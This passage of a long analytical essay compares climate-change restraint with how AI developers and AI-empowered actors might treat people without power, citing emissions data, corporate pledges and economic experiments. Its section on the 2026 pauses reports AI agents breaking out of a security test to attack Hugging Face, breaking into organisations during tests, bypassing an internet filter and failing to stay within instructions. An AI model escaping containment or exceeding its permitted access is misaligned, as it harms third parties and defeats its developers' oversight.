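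According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), solar and wind power avoided 0.28 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2010 and 4.1 billion in 2025, and are expected to avoid 4.6 billion in 2026. Deng and colleagues' estimate of 10.3 billion tonnes for 2025 covered all clean electricity. About half of the emissions that renewables and electric vehicles avoid are in China, according to the Global Carbon Project.

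All such figures depend on what people would have built otherwise. Most clean energy probably displaces fossil power that people would have built to meet the same demand, as Hausfather (2026) argues in *What if the world hadn't built wind and solar?*, although cheap electricity may also lead people to use somewhat more. He is replying to sceptics who point out that fossil fuels generate more electricity than ever, with records for coal in 2024 and gas in 2025, and conclude that clean energy merely adds to the total.

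The small fall in fossil emissions that scientists expect for 2026 comes mainly from higher fuel prices rather than costly restraint. Emissions from oil are set to drop by 1.9 per cent, while those from coal rise by 0.6 per cent. The war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and raised the price of petrol and diesel by between 10 and 50 per cent in the United States, China and the EU. MeteoWeb reports that electric vehicles account for only about a fifth of the fall in oil emissions, and that higher prices explain nearly all the rest.

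These figures allow a rough estimate of emissions without the shock. Electric vehicles avoided 190 million tonnes in 2025 and should avoid 240 million in 2026. If the extra 50 million is a fifth of the fall in oil emissions, oil emissions will fall by about 250 million tonnes, 200 million of them because of the shock. Total fossil emissions are set to fall by only about 150 million tonnes, so without the shock they would have risen by some 50 million, or 0.1 per cent. This ignores any switch from oil and gas to coal, and the margin of error on total emissions is much larger than this estimated rise. But the estimate is consistent with Plumer (2026), who reports in *The Iran War Unexpectedly Drove Down Carbon Emissions This Year* that before the war analysts had expected a slight rise. Gulf News reports that Le Quéré expects emissions to rebound when the oil crisis ends.

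Current trends will not bring a lasting fall in emissions soon either. The analysis projects that economic growth would add 2.59 billion tonnes to annual emissions between 2025 and 2028. Clean technologies would prevent 1.64 billion tonnes of that at their present growth rates, and 2.04 billion if people adopted them faster.

Most buyers of clean energy are giving nothing up. AP reported in December 2026 that a solar company in Bangkok had no free dates for rooftop installations until after February, and its owner said that customers would have their own electricity in a war or a flood. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) estimates that clean electricity could cut about 60 per cent of global emissions at little or no extra cost, mainly in power and road transport. The other 40 per cent is harder to cut and often costs more; it comes from sources such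 as aircraft, ships, industrial heat and farming. The commission finds fast progress only where the economics are already favourable. This is what we would expect if the duty to future people bound weakly, though clean alternatives for aircraft and steelworks are also less mature.

In the late 2010s German electricity customers were paying more than €20 billion a year in surcharges for renewable power, about 0.7 per cent of GDP, though many large industrial users were largely exempt. As an early buyer, Germany created a market for solar panels when they were expensive, which helped make them cheap for everyone else. Its motives were mixed, but few rich countries have paid as much for a benefit that went mostly to foreigners and later generations.

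### What the cases have in common

| Case | Cost | Who paid | Gain to the restrained party | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | About 1.8% of British income a year for 60 years, and 5,000 lives | Merchants, consumers, taxpayers, sailors | No material gain; some prestige | Abolitionist voters at home |
| Ozone treaty | $21 billion for the United States | Producers and consumers of CFCs | An estimated $3.6 trillion for Americans | Other governments, through trade limits and a fund |
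| Foreign aid | About 0.3% of donors' income a year; 1% in Norway | Taxpayers | Influence, some exports | Nobody |
| German climate law | Uncertain; tighter limits on emissions | Energy users, later taxpayers | Small share of the climate benefit; more freedom for young Germans after 2030 | Constitutional Court, at the request of living claimants |
| Welsh Act | Small; some forgone projects | Public bodies, road users | Money saved on projects | A commissioner and auditors, without power to compel |
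| Clean energy | Little or nothing now; high for early buyers | Early on, electricity customers | Cheap power, cleaner air, less imported fuel | Mostly nobody; market prices |

Countries showed the most restraint where they benefited from it. Nearly every country gave up CFCs, and solar power is spreading whether or not climate talks succeed. Where restraint meant a real loss, most governments gave up a fraction of 1 per cent of income or made rules they could later relax. Any enforcement came from living people. The climate record is similar, so climate change does not look like an unusually unfavourable example.

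Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the largest exception, and Kaufmann and Pape chose to study it because it was so extreme. It shows that a duty to people who cannot retaliate can bind a powerful country at great cost, but not that this happens often. Scandinavian aid and the German solar surcharge are smaller exceptions that also lasted for years. All three occurred in countries with competitive elections, where people who cared about outsiders could reward or punish politicians on the outsiders' behalf. But elected British governments also cut aid and lowered the duty on slave-grown sugar, so competitive elections do not guarantee such restraint.

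The two most generous examples, the slave trade campaign and Norwegian aid, helped people already alive. None of the cases clearly shows a country giving up 1 per cent of its income each year, the share in the climate survey, for people not yet born.

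## What the record predicts about AI-empowered actors

In the historical cases, the most expensive restraint lasted where people who cared about outsiders could vote for or against those in charge. An AI-empowered actor would have much less to fear from such people. How it treated everyone else would depend more on its sense of duty to them, and the climate record gives some idea of how strong that might be.

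No such actor exists yet. The companies most likely to become one, or to create one for a government, still need engineers, customers, investors and planning authorities. When they hold back today, it may be because they need these groups, so they may behave better now than they would if they needed nobody.

### Losing the need for other people

*The Intelligence Curse*, a book about what happens when AI can do most paid work, names three possible reasons why states have come to treat ordinary people better over the past few centuries: moral and political change since the Enlightenment, growing wealth, and the states' own interest in a free, prosperous and educated population. The book concentrates on the last, arguing that powerful organisations look after people who bring in money or who can threaten their hold on power by voting or rebelling. Mohseni's bargaining condition contains the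 same two elements, need and fear.

The argument runs as follows.

1. A government that taxes its citizens' work earns more if they are healthy and educated, so it builds schools and hospitals. A company that needs programmers pays them well.
2. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, profits and taxes come from data centres, robots and the companies that own them. Spending on people no longer brings a return.
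3. People without wages have little to bargain with. A strike by workers whom nobody needs harms only the strikers.
4. If machines also staff the army and the civil service, a ruler no longer has to worry about soldiers who refuse to fire.
5. Competition penalises generosity. A state that taxes its AI companies to support its citizens may fall behind one that does not.

People may still want human teachers for their children, but *The Intelligence Curse* argues that this does not matter if nobody with money has a reason to fund the schools.

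The main evidence in *The Intelligence Curse* comes from states that fund themselves from oil or minerals instead of taxes. Many of them neglect their people, which economists call the resource curse. The book predicts that AI will have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and needs people to pump it. It suggests watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

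But some resource-rich states have treated their people well. The book quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. Deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

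Eibl and Hertog try to explain why some rulers share oil wealth by looking at the threats those rulers believe they face. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion, so he had a reason to win people over. If fear explains his generosity, a ruler whom nobody could overthrow might not have been generous. Norway is a more hopeful example, because Norwegians could already vote when oil was discovered and did not need to threaten anyone. The argument that AI-empowered actors will neglect people who cannot threaten them is therefore weakest where people keep real control over those who own the AI systems.

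Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again, but pensioners and their children vote. Official aid is a better test because it goes to people who neither work for rich countries nor vote in them. Rich countries spend about a third of 1 per cent of national income on it.

The argument concerns incentives, but people sometimes act against their incentives because they care about others. *The Intelligence Curse* is too sweeping when it claims that powerful actors never do. The climate record gives an idea of how much care achieves when powerful people have no other reason to help.

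### Four claims

The climate record suggests four claims about how AI-empowered actors would treat people who had no power over them. The table gives the evidence that would count against each claim.

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Professed concern says little about conduct | Actors who promise more give up clearly more than similar actors who promise less |
| Restraint appears where it is cheap or also serves the actor | Actors repeatedly give up large gains that they could safely have kept |
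| Voluntary pledges lapse when costs rise or rivals defect | Pledges survive expensive years and defections about as well as they survive easy years |
| Breaches take the form of delay and redefinition | Most of those who fall short say so plainly or openly reject the duty |

The last claim follows from what Gardiner calls moral corruption, the temptation to disguise a breach of duty. It already has one large exception, because the United States has openly left the Paris Agreement twice.

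### Company climate targets that ended in 2020

Company climate targets are a useful test because most companies set them voluntarily, and many of the people they would protect are not yet born. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined the outcomes of targets that 1,041 companies had set for 2020. These companies directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas that year, about 5 per cent of the world total.

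| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped mentioning it | 320 | 31% |

Most companies met their emissions targets, which is evidence against the claim that professed concern is a poor guide to conduct. This evidence is weaker if the targets were easy, and success was most common in industries that emit relatively little, such as health care and finance. In the energy industry, only two companies reported missing their targets, but about 39 per cent stopped mentioning them. The study also cannot be used to determine how much companies would have cut their emissions without targets.

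A target that disappeared was not always a broken promise, because some companies replaced theirs with a more ambitious one for a later year. As a group, the companies whose targets disappeared also cut emissions about as much as those that succeeded. But Jiang and colleagues could calculate the results for targets on total emissions, and 63 per cent of the companies that had stopped mentioning such a target would have missed it. If that rate held for all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 202 missed, in addition to the 88 that reported missing theirs. On that estimate, about 70 per cent of all misses were by companies that had stopped mentioning the target. This fits the claim about delay and redefinition well.

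Most of the 88 companies that reported a miss were still not frank about it with the public. Of the 78 whose sustainability reports could be found, 26 acknowledged the failure and 16 used a word such as "missed". Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all twelve were announcing successes.

Silence was also safer for companies that missed their climate targets. Companies that announced targets got better press and higher environmental ratings, and those that missed them suffered no measurable loss of either. Newspapers covered only three failures, all of which the companies had admitted. Shares in two of the three, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, then did 4 to 6 per cent worse than expected over about ten days. Two companies are far too few to establish a cause, but a manager who noticed them would have had a reason not to admit a missed target.

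The same findings can support a more favorable interpretation. If companies faced no penalty for missing a target, the 633 that met theirs were not forced to, and some may have done so because they felt obliged to.

Targets for later years are proving harder to meet. Tonello (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84 per cent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025. Among those with a target for direct emissions, such as those from their own furnaces and vehicles, 58 per cent reported that those emissions had stayed flat or risen since 2021. They may still meet their targets, but only 24 per cent of the sustainability executives who answered a poll were confident about most of their goals. When asked what might make their company weaken or delay a target, 55 per cent chose cost, the most common answer.

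The median company's emissions from purchased electricity fell by 39 per cent between 2021 and 2025 based on the grids that supplied it, and by 59 per cent once companies counted their contracts and certificates for renewable power. Median direct emissions did not fall. The claim about cheap restraint predicts this pattern, since a contract for solar power is often cheap and a certificate cheaper still, while a new furnace is expensive. The 20-point difference between the two electricity figures came from those contracts and certificates, not from cleaner grids.

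### The end of the banking alliance

In 2021 banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024 after promising more drilling. Six of the largest American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance before he took office in January (ESG Dive, 2025). Canada's six largest followed, and then European banks began to leave. In August the alliance proposed ending membership and becoming a source of guidance, and in October it closed.

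From the order of departures, the banks seem to have abandoned the pledge as their rivals did, but they also faced a new legal threat. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke competition law, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). A bank might have left to avoid a lawsuit while keeping its own targets, as several said they would. Two months after leaving, Wells Fargo dropped its target for the emissions it finances, which makes that explanation harder to accept in its case.

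Whatever their motives, the banks responded to American politicians, who could investigate them for belonging to the alliance. They faced no such threat for leaving it from people who will be born in 2080.

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, the equivalent group for investment companies, survived by asking less of its members. It suspended its work in January 2025, soon after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, left. In October it returned without the requirement that members aim for net zero by 2050. Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reports that the group cited "jurisdictional realities" as the reason.

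### Technology companies' emissions during the AI build-out

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta set some of the most ambitious corporate climate targets around 2020, before the generative AI boom. They then began rapidly building AI data centres. Scripps News' *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (2026) compares their latest figures.

| Company | Target | Rise in emissions in the latest year | Position on the target |
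|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Net zero by 2030, including suppliers | 45% | Under review |
| Microsoft | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | 25% | Unchanged |
| Google | Net zero by 2030 | 18% | Unchanged |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | 16% | Unchanged |

Google also promised to halve its emissions from operations and parts of its supply chain between 2019 and 2030, a pledge it calls "intentionally aspirational", according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026). Those emissions have instead risen by about 81 per cent. Google has not withdrawn the target, but it would have to cut emissions from their current level by 72 per cent in five years, or about 23 per cent a year, to meet it.

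Meta announced in November 2026 that it was reviewing its 2030 net zero target. eNCA's *Meta says 'reevaluating' 2030 net zero target amid AI buildout* (2026) describes the review as the latest step in a broad corporate retreat. Two Meta executives said the company had expected steady growth and falling clean energy costs when it chose the target. So it made the promise assuming it would be cheap to keep. Meta deserves some credit for saying so, since its rivals have not publicly reconsidered targets that look just as far out of reach.

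Some companies are also changing what they measure. Amazon has added a goal of cutting emissions per unit of electricity by 65 per cent, which it could meet even if its total emissions rose. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) observes that the standard has moved from cutting total emissions to keeping them from rising even faster. In May, Bloomberg's *Microsoft in Talks to Ax Energy Pledge Amid Data Center Boom* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that Microsoft might delay or abandon its target of matching its electricity use with renewable power hour by hour.

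By contrast, one decision by Microsoft made the company look worse. It stopped using certain renewable energy certificates, which had lowered its reported emissions without adding clean power to the grid. The Next Web's *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%* (2026) reports that emissions rose by 4.1 million tonnes, from 16.2 to 20.3 million. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) states that purchased electricity grew from nearly 2 to 13 per cent of the total, which accounts for about 2.3 million tonnes of the increase. Emissions would still have risen by about 11 per cent without that, so the more honest accounting explains only part of the increase.

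The companies have also made real efforts. Microsoft estimates that its emissions would have been 34 million tonnes without four of its measures, including carbon-free electricity. Google estimates that clean energy contracts and greater efficiency kept its footprint to a fifth of what it would have been. These are the companies' own calculations, and a company with a large electricity bill would have bought efficient computers anyway. But they have also paid for some things that bring little immediate return. Microsoft is by far the largest corporate buyer of carbon removal. The contracts it signed in 2025 should remove 45 million tonnes over 30 years, an average of 1.5 million a year, or about 7 per cent of its current annual emissions.

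Microsoft has done better on water than on emissions. In its 2025 financial year, it replenished more water than it withdrew for the first time. Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* (2026) describes the company's "Community-First" approach as a way to counter local opposition to data centres. Neighbours who worry about their wells can go to a planning meeting and stop a project, which future people cannot do. The comparison is imperfect, because restoring a wetland is easier than making steel without coal, but the difference is what one would expect if companies responded mainly to people who can obstruct them.

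### Promises by AI developers

AI developers have made many promises to the public, often to people who have no contract with them and no vote on what they do.

In 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Nine more companies joined later. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored 83 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, though some may have had good security that they did not wish to describe. Companies that had signed the same text scored very differently, which supports the claim that a promise alone is weak evidence of conduct.

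Other promises have lapsed or changed.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for research into controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the research team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share.

In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, after thousands of its employees protested against a military contract. It removed the promise in February 2025, and two senior executives wrote of a global competition for leadership in AI. The people such weapons might kill had no part in either decision. Google's staff had won the promise for them when skilled engineers were hard to replace. An employer that no longer needed engineers could have ignored the protest.

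In February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment it had made in 2023 to pause training or deployment if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

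The claim about rivals predicts this lapse, but Anthropic's argument is better than most governments' excuses on climate. Cutting a tonne of CO2 does some good whatever other countries do, whereas a pause by one developer may achieve nothing if another builds the same system a few months later. But every developer can use this argument, and each judges for itself whether it is more careful than the rest. Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, which counts somewhat against the claim that those in power break commitments by quietly redefining them. It also replaced the pause with published safety plans and risk reports, which are less demanding.

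### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a charity. When it started taking investors' money in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. It promised that anything above the cap would go to the charity, for the benefit of humanity. The cap was meant for a future in which AI earned enormous profits.

OpenAI removed its profit cap in October 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares instead.

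As an illustration, if investors had put in $10 billion with returns capped at 100 times their investment, the first $1 trillion would have belonged to them.

| Final value of the company | Charity's part with the cap | Charity's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

This calculation leaves out employees' shares, the lower caps that applied to later investors, and the foundation's right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold. On these numbers, the charity does better under the new arrangement if the company ends up worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and much worse if AI makes the company as rich as the cap's designers imagined. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the plan to remove the cap as a sign of where AI companies' incentives lead.

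OpenAI at one point planned to end the charity's formal control of the company. It dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and it kept that part of the promise because their legal power over the charity's assets let them enforce it.

Some promises to share wealth are too recent to judge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If they do so within a few years, it will be substantial evidence against the claim that powerful people restrain themselves only when it requires little sacrifice. The founders would still choose who received the money, so nobody else would have a right to receive it.

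### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence against the four claims comes from the summer and autumn of 2026, when leading developers slowed down of their own accord.

In July, agents built by OpenAI broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

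OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company paused other training of its most capable models, along with tests and any use of them with outside tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its instructions.

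No law required these steps, and taking them risked giving rivals an advantage. OpenAI held back even as Anthropic and Google both announced new models in the last ten days of September. This is the opposite of what one would expect if restraint lapses when rivals press ahead. Anthropic's pause also fits the claims poorly, because it came six months after the company had given up its promise to pause. Its written policy was a poor guide to its conduct, which was better than the policy required.

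It is less clear that the pauses protected people without power. Hugging Face could sue, and governments could investigate. A system that ignores its instructions is also a bad product, because businesses could hardly trust it with their accounts. Car makers recall vehicles with faulty brakes for similar reasons. Those recalls protect pedestrians as well as drivers, but they are little evidence of what car makers would do for pedestrians alone.

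Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a company feels strongly bound to people who have no power over it. She thinks a company like that has a 95 per cent chance of shelving a faulty model, and a company that cares only about customers and lawsuits has an 80 per cent chance. After the company shelves the model, her estimate rises only from 40 to 44 per cent. If the model had been reliable, profitable and harmful only to people who could not complain, she might have lowered the second probability to 10 per cent, and the same decision would have raised her estimate to 86 per cent.

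The pauses were also short, or had no fixed length. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, six days after the August hold ended. The company had said what it was waiting for, so it would be unfair to call the release a lapse. But a hold of a few weeks is weak evidence of what a developer would do if safety required it to stop for two years.

### A call to slow down and a voluntary accord

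On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting such evaluators. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Admitting evaluators is a real concession, because they could embarrass the company, but it does not slow the company down. The parts of the plan that would do so depend on other people's agreement, and Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay appeared. That was consistent with the essay, which did not ask any company to stop alone. Many players in the Intergenerational Goods Game behaved similarly, taking less once a vote ensured that everyone else would too. But a company that had no intention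 of slowing down could also have accepted the evaluators and blamed its rivals for the rest. Telling these motives apart will take an actual agreement and a year or two of keeping it.

Such an agreement would have opponents. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, indicated that he did not think an industry-wide slowdown was necessary, though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security. Competitors who agree to restrict what they produce may also face problems under competition law, as the banks did.

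The White House accord of 29 September is less demanding. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

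Any large company is familiar with auditors and board committees, which reassure investors and insurers as well as the public. The accord may also make Congress less likely to pass a law with penalties. A company with no concern for outsiders could therefore have signed it. The 2023 commitments suggest that some signatories will do most of what they promised and others very little. An early sign that the accord constrains signatories more than this would be a company delaying a product on its auditor's advice while a competitor released a similar one.

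All of this restraint was meant to prevent accidents, break-ins and misuse, which threaten the companies and their customers along with everyone else. None of it was meant to protect the people *The Intelligence Curse* describes, whose work AI may replace, leaving them nothing to bargain with. No major developer is known to have held back a safe and profitable system for their sake, which would mean giving up profit it could keep.

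## Where the comparison between climate and AI fails

Most of the people an AI-empowered actor could harm would already be alive, whereas the climate record mainly concerns people not yet born. Both groups may lack power over those who can harm them, but some of their other differences suggest that an AI-empowered actor would show more restraint than the climate record implies, and others suggest it would show less.

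### Living people who can speak for themselves

Surveys suggest that people care less about lives in the distant future. In 1994 Maureen Cropper and colleagues reported a survey of about 3,000 American households, which asked people to compare programmes that would save lives at different times. The median respondent thought that saving 45 people in a hundred years was equivalent to saving one person today. If people discount future lives that steeply, the living can expect far better treatment than future generations. But Shane Frederick showed in 2003 that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and some of his questions revealed little or no preference for people alive today.

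Living people also have names and faces, and psychologists long believed that this makes others more generous. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave people $5 for answering a survey and then asked for a donation. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. An earlier paper, *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003), suggested that even a name was unnecessary. It found that people were more willing to compensate strangers who had already lost money than strangers who were about to lose it.

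Later attempts to repeat such findings have mostly failed. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* entry lists one replication of the 2007 paper, in which Maier and colleagues found no effect. Their margin of error implies that identifying the victim explained at most 0.3 per cent of the variation in what people gave. Another well-known experiment, repeated with about 2,000 Americans, also showed no difference between an identified victim and an unidentified one. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed an earlier meta-analysis and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect was close to zero.

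An AI-empowered actor would know most people only as statistics. A government that cut payments to 40 million people without work, for example, would meet hardly any of them.

The ability to speak probably matters more. In a dictator game run by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, some recipients could send the dictator a written message afterwards but could do nothing else. The share of dictators who gave nothing fell from about 40 to 20 per cent. Future people cannot send such messages. Powerful people can avoid receiving them, however, and many players in the earlier experiments stopped sharing once they could opt out of the game.

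### People who owe their existence to the harm

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described what he called the non-identity problem. Suppose a government uses up natural resources instead of conserving them. Its choice affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two different people exist than if it had conserved. Someone born in 2200 into the poorer world would not have existed if the government had chosen conservation. Her life is hard but worth living, so the choice has not made her worse off. If an act is wrong only when it makes somebody worse off, the government did not wrong her.

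Parfit rejected this conclusion, holding that it makes no moral difference whether the same people or different people would have lived in the better world. The argument could still give the living an excuse to neglect future generations, but nobody could use it against a worker who is already alive when a machine takes her job. If the excuse affects behaviour, living people should fare better than the climate record suggests.

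Matthew Kopec and Justin Bruner tested this with a modified dictator game in 2022. Each dictator had $1 and 11 possible recipients, each matched to a different gift, from nothing to the full dollar in steps of 10 cents. The size of the gift therefore determined who received it. A person who got 10 cents could not complain that she might have got 50, because the 50 cents would have gone to someone else. Dictators gave an average of 15.5 per cent, compared with 23.8 per cent in the ordinary game.

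In *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem*, Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025) suspected that the number of possible recipients had caused the drop. They repeated the experiment with 814 Americans and added a version in which a computer picked one of 11 recipients at random after the dictator chose an amount. Each person played all three versions in random order.

In people's first decisions, the average gift did not differ significantly between versions. Across all three decisions, people gave about 1.1 cents less than in the ordinary game when the recipient was random, and 1.4 cents less when the gift determined the recipient. Chance could easily explain the gap between the two drops, so the small decrease seems to come from the larger pool of recipients. About two-thirds of people gave the same amount every time. Most also agreed that using up resources harms future generations,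 even after reading Parfit's argument.

All 11 recipients already existed, so the game only imitates the real problem. Still, the larger study suggests that few people use the excuse. If so, removing it would do little for people already alive. The advantage would also fade, because an actor that held power for a century would influence who was born in that time, and its later subjects would owe their existence to its rule.

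### Direct harm

The CO2 from one car mixes with everyone else's and does damage over centuries, so no driver can identify the people their emissions harm, whereas an actor that seized a town's farmland would know whom it had hurt.

People are often reluctant to hurt strangers directly, even when the strangers cannot retaliate. Molly Crockett and colleagues reported in 2014 that most people in their experiment wanted more money for giving an anonymous stranger an extra electric shock than for taking one themselves. This fits List's finding that most players with the dictator's role in a dictator game took nothing from a stranger who had earned the money.

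AI could also put distance between the person who gives an order and the people the order harms. In a 2025 study by Nils Köbis and colleagues, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were honest when they could hand the reporting to an AI system by setting it a vague goal, such as maximising profit. An official who asks a system to "reduce unrest" may likewise avoid thinking about how it will do so.

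Directness also matters less if the main danger is neglect. *The Intelligence Curse* mostly describes owners who stop paying for people they no longer need, which is more like failing to give than attacking.

### Rivals to blame

A government can refuse to cut emissions because other countries continue to pollute, but an actor that had already defeated its rivals would not have that excuse. In the Intergenerational Goods Game without a vote, 68 per cent of players took no more than a fair share, so one player deciding alone would have preserved the pool far more often than groups of five did.

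That advantage comes only after someone has won the AI race, and act65 (2025) argues in the blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* that the period before then could be worse than climate politics. In climate politics, countries meet every year and can respond to one another's conduct, and pollution eventually harms the polluters. An AI race might have only one decisive round, and the first developer's lead could grow. Rivals also cannot easily see how far ahead another laboratory is or how careful it has been. Each developer therefore has a reason to race whatever the others do.

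The contrast makes climate change look easier than it has been. Most of the damage from a tonne of CO2 falls on future generations, so polluters may not suffer enough to change course, and three decades of annual meetings have not brought emissions down. The post also discusses the objection to its own argument that a developer wins the prize only if it can control what it builds, and hurrying makes losing control more likely. If developers believed this, some would have a selfish reason to slow down.

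*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has worked on climate change for many years, suggests that an agreement might be easier to reach on AI than on climate, because there are billions of emitters but only a handful of leading AI laboratories and a dozen or two states that matter. The essay also points out that restraint is harder to argue for with AI, which may bring benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that nobody ever claimed for fossil fuels. A developer that wants to press ahead can say, perhaps sincerely, that delay would cause deaths.

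### What generosity would cost

Cutting emissions quickly is expensive for people alive today, but supporting everyone else might be very cheap for an actor that AI had made extremely rich. Suppose 8 billion people each need $10,000 a year. That comes to $80 trillion, about two-thirds of what the world now produces. The table shows how the cost depends on the actor's income. The last column assumes the actor gives 0.33 per cent of its income, the share of national income that rich countries give in aid.

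| Actor's yearly income | Share needed to give everyone $10,000 | Each person's income if the actor gives 0.33% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | 80% | $41 |
| $1,000 trillion | 8% | $413 |
| $10,000 trillion | 0.8% | $4,125 |
| $100,000 trillion | 0.08% | $41,250 |

An actor with an income of about $24,000 trillion, some 200 times present world output, could give everyone the full $10,000 while being no more generous than today's aid donors, so a weak sense of duty would be enough. In Gardiner's model, by contrast, a generation stopped polluting only if it gave its successor's losses more than a third of the weight it gave its own gains.

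A simple formula shows how far a little concern could go. Suppose the actor divides an income Y between itself and everyone else, so as to maximise

ln(Y − G) + w ln(G)

Here G is the total the actor gives, and w is the weight it puts on everyone else's wellbeing compared with its own. The logarithms mean that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have many. The actor does best by giving the share w / (1 + w). With w at 0.01, it gives just under 1 per cent, which out of $10,000 trillion is about $12,000 per person.

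The formula assumes that the actor gives the same share however rich it becomes, as aid donors roughly have. But AI may never produce such wealth, and some resources, such as land, would stay scarce even if it did. An actor that wanted the Mediterranean coast for itself, or all the available power for its data centres, would have to give up something it wanted in order to share.

### How the very rich give today

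Some people already have far more money than they can spend on themselves. In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett founded the Giving Pledge, through which billionaires publicly promise to give most of their wealth to charity. More than 250 people from 30 countries have joined, according to The Giving Pledge's *Fact Sheet* (2026). They choose which causes to support and when to give, whether during their lives or in their wills.

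*Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), a critical report by the Institute for Policy Studies' Charity Reform Initiative, followed the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed the pledge in 2010. Of these, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283 per cent, or about 9 per cent a year, even after their gifts. Only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half. Together, the 2010 signatories had given about $206 billion, less than a quarter of the $908 billion the 32 billionaires still held.

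Living signatories can still keep the promise in their wills, so those who have died are a fairer test. Of the 22 who had died, eight had given away at least half of their wealth, including what they left to charity. The other 14 fell short even though they could no longer use the money. Half of a billion dollars would usually be enough to leave their children well off, as many people want to do.

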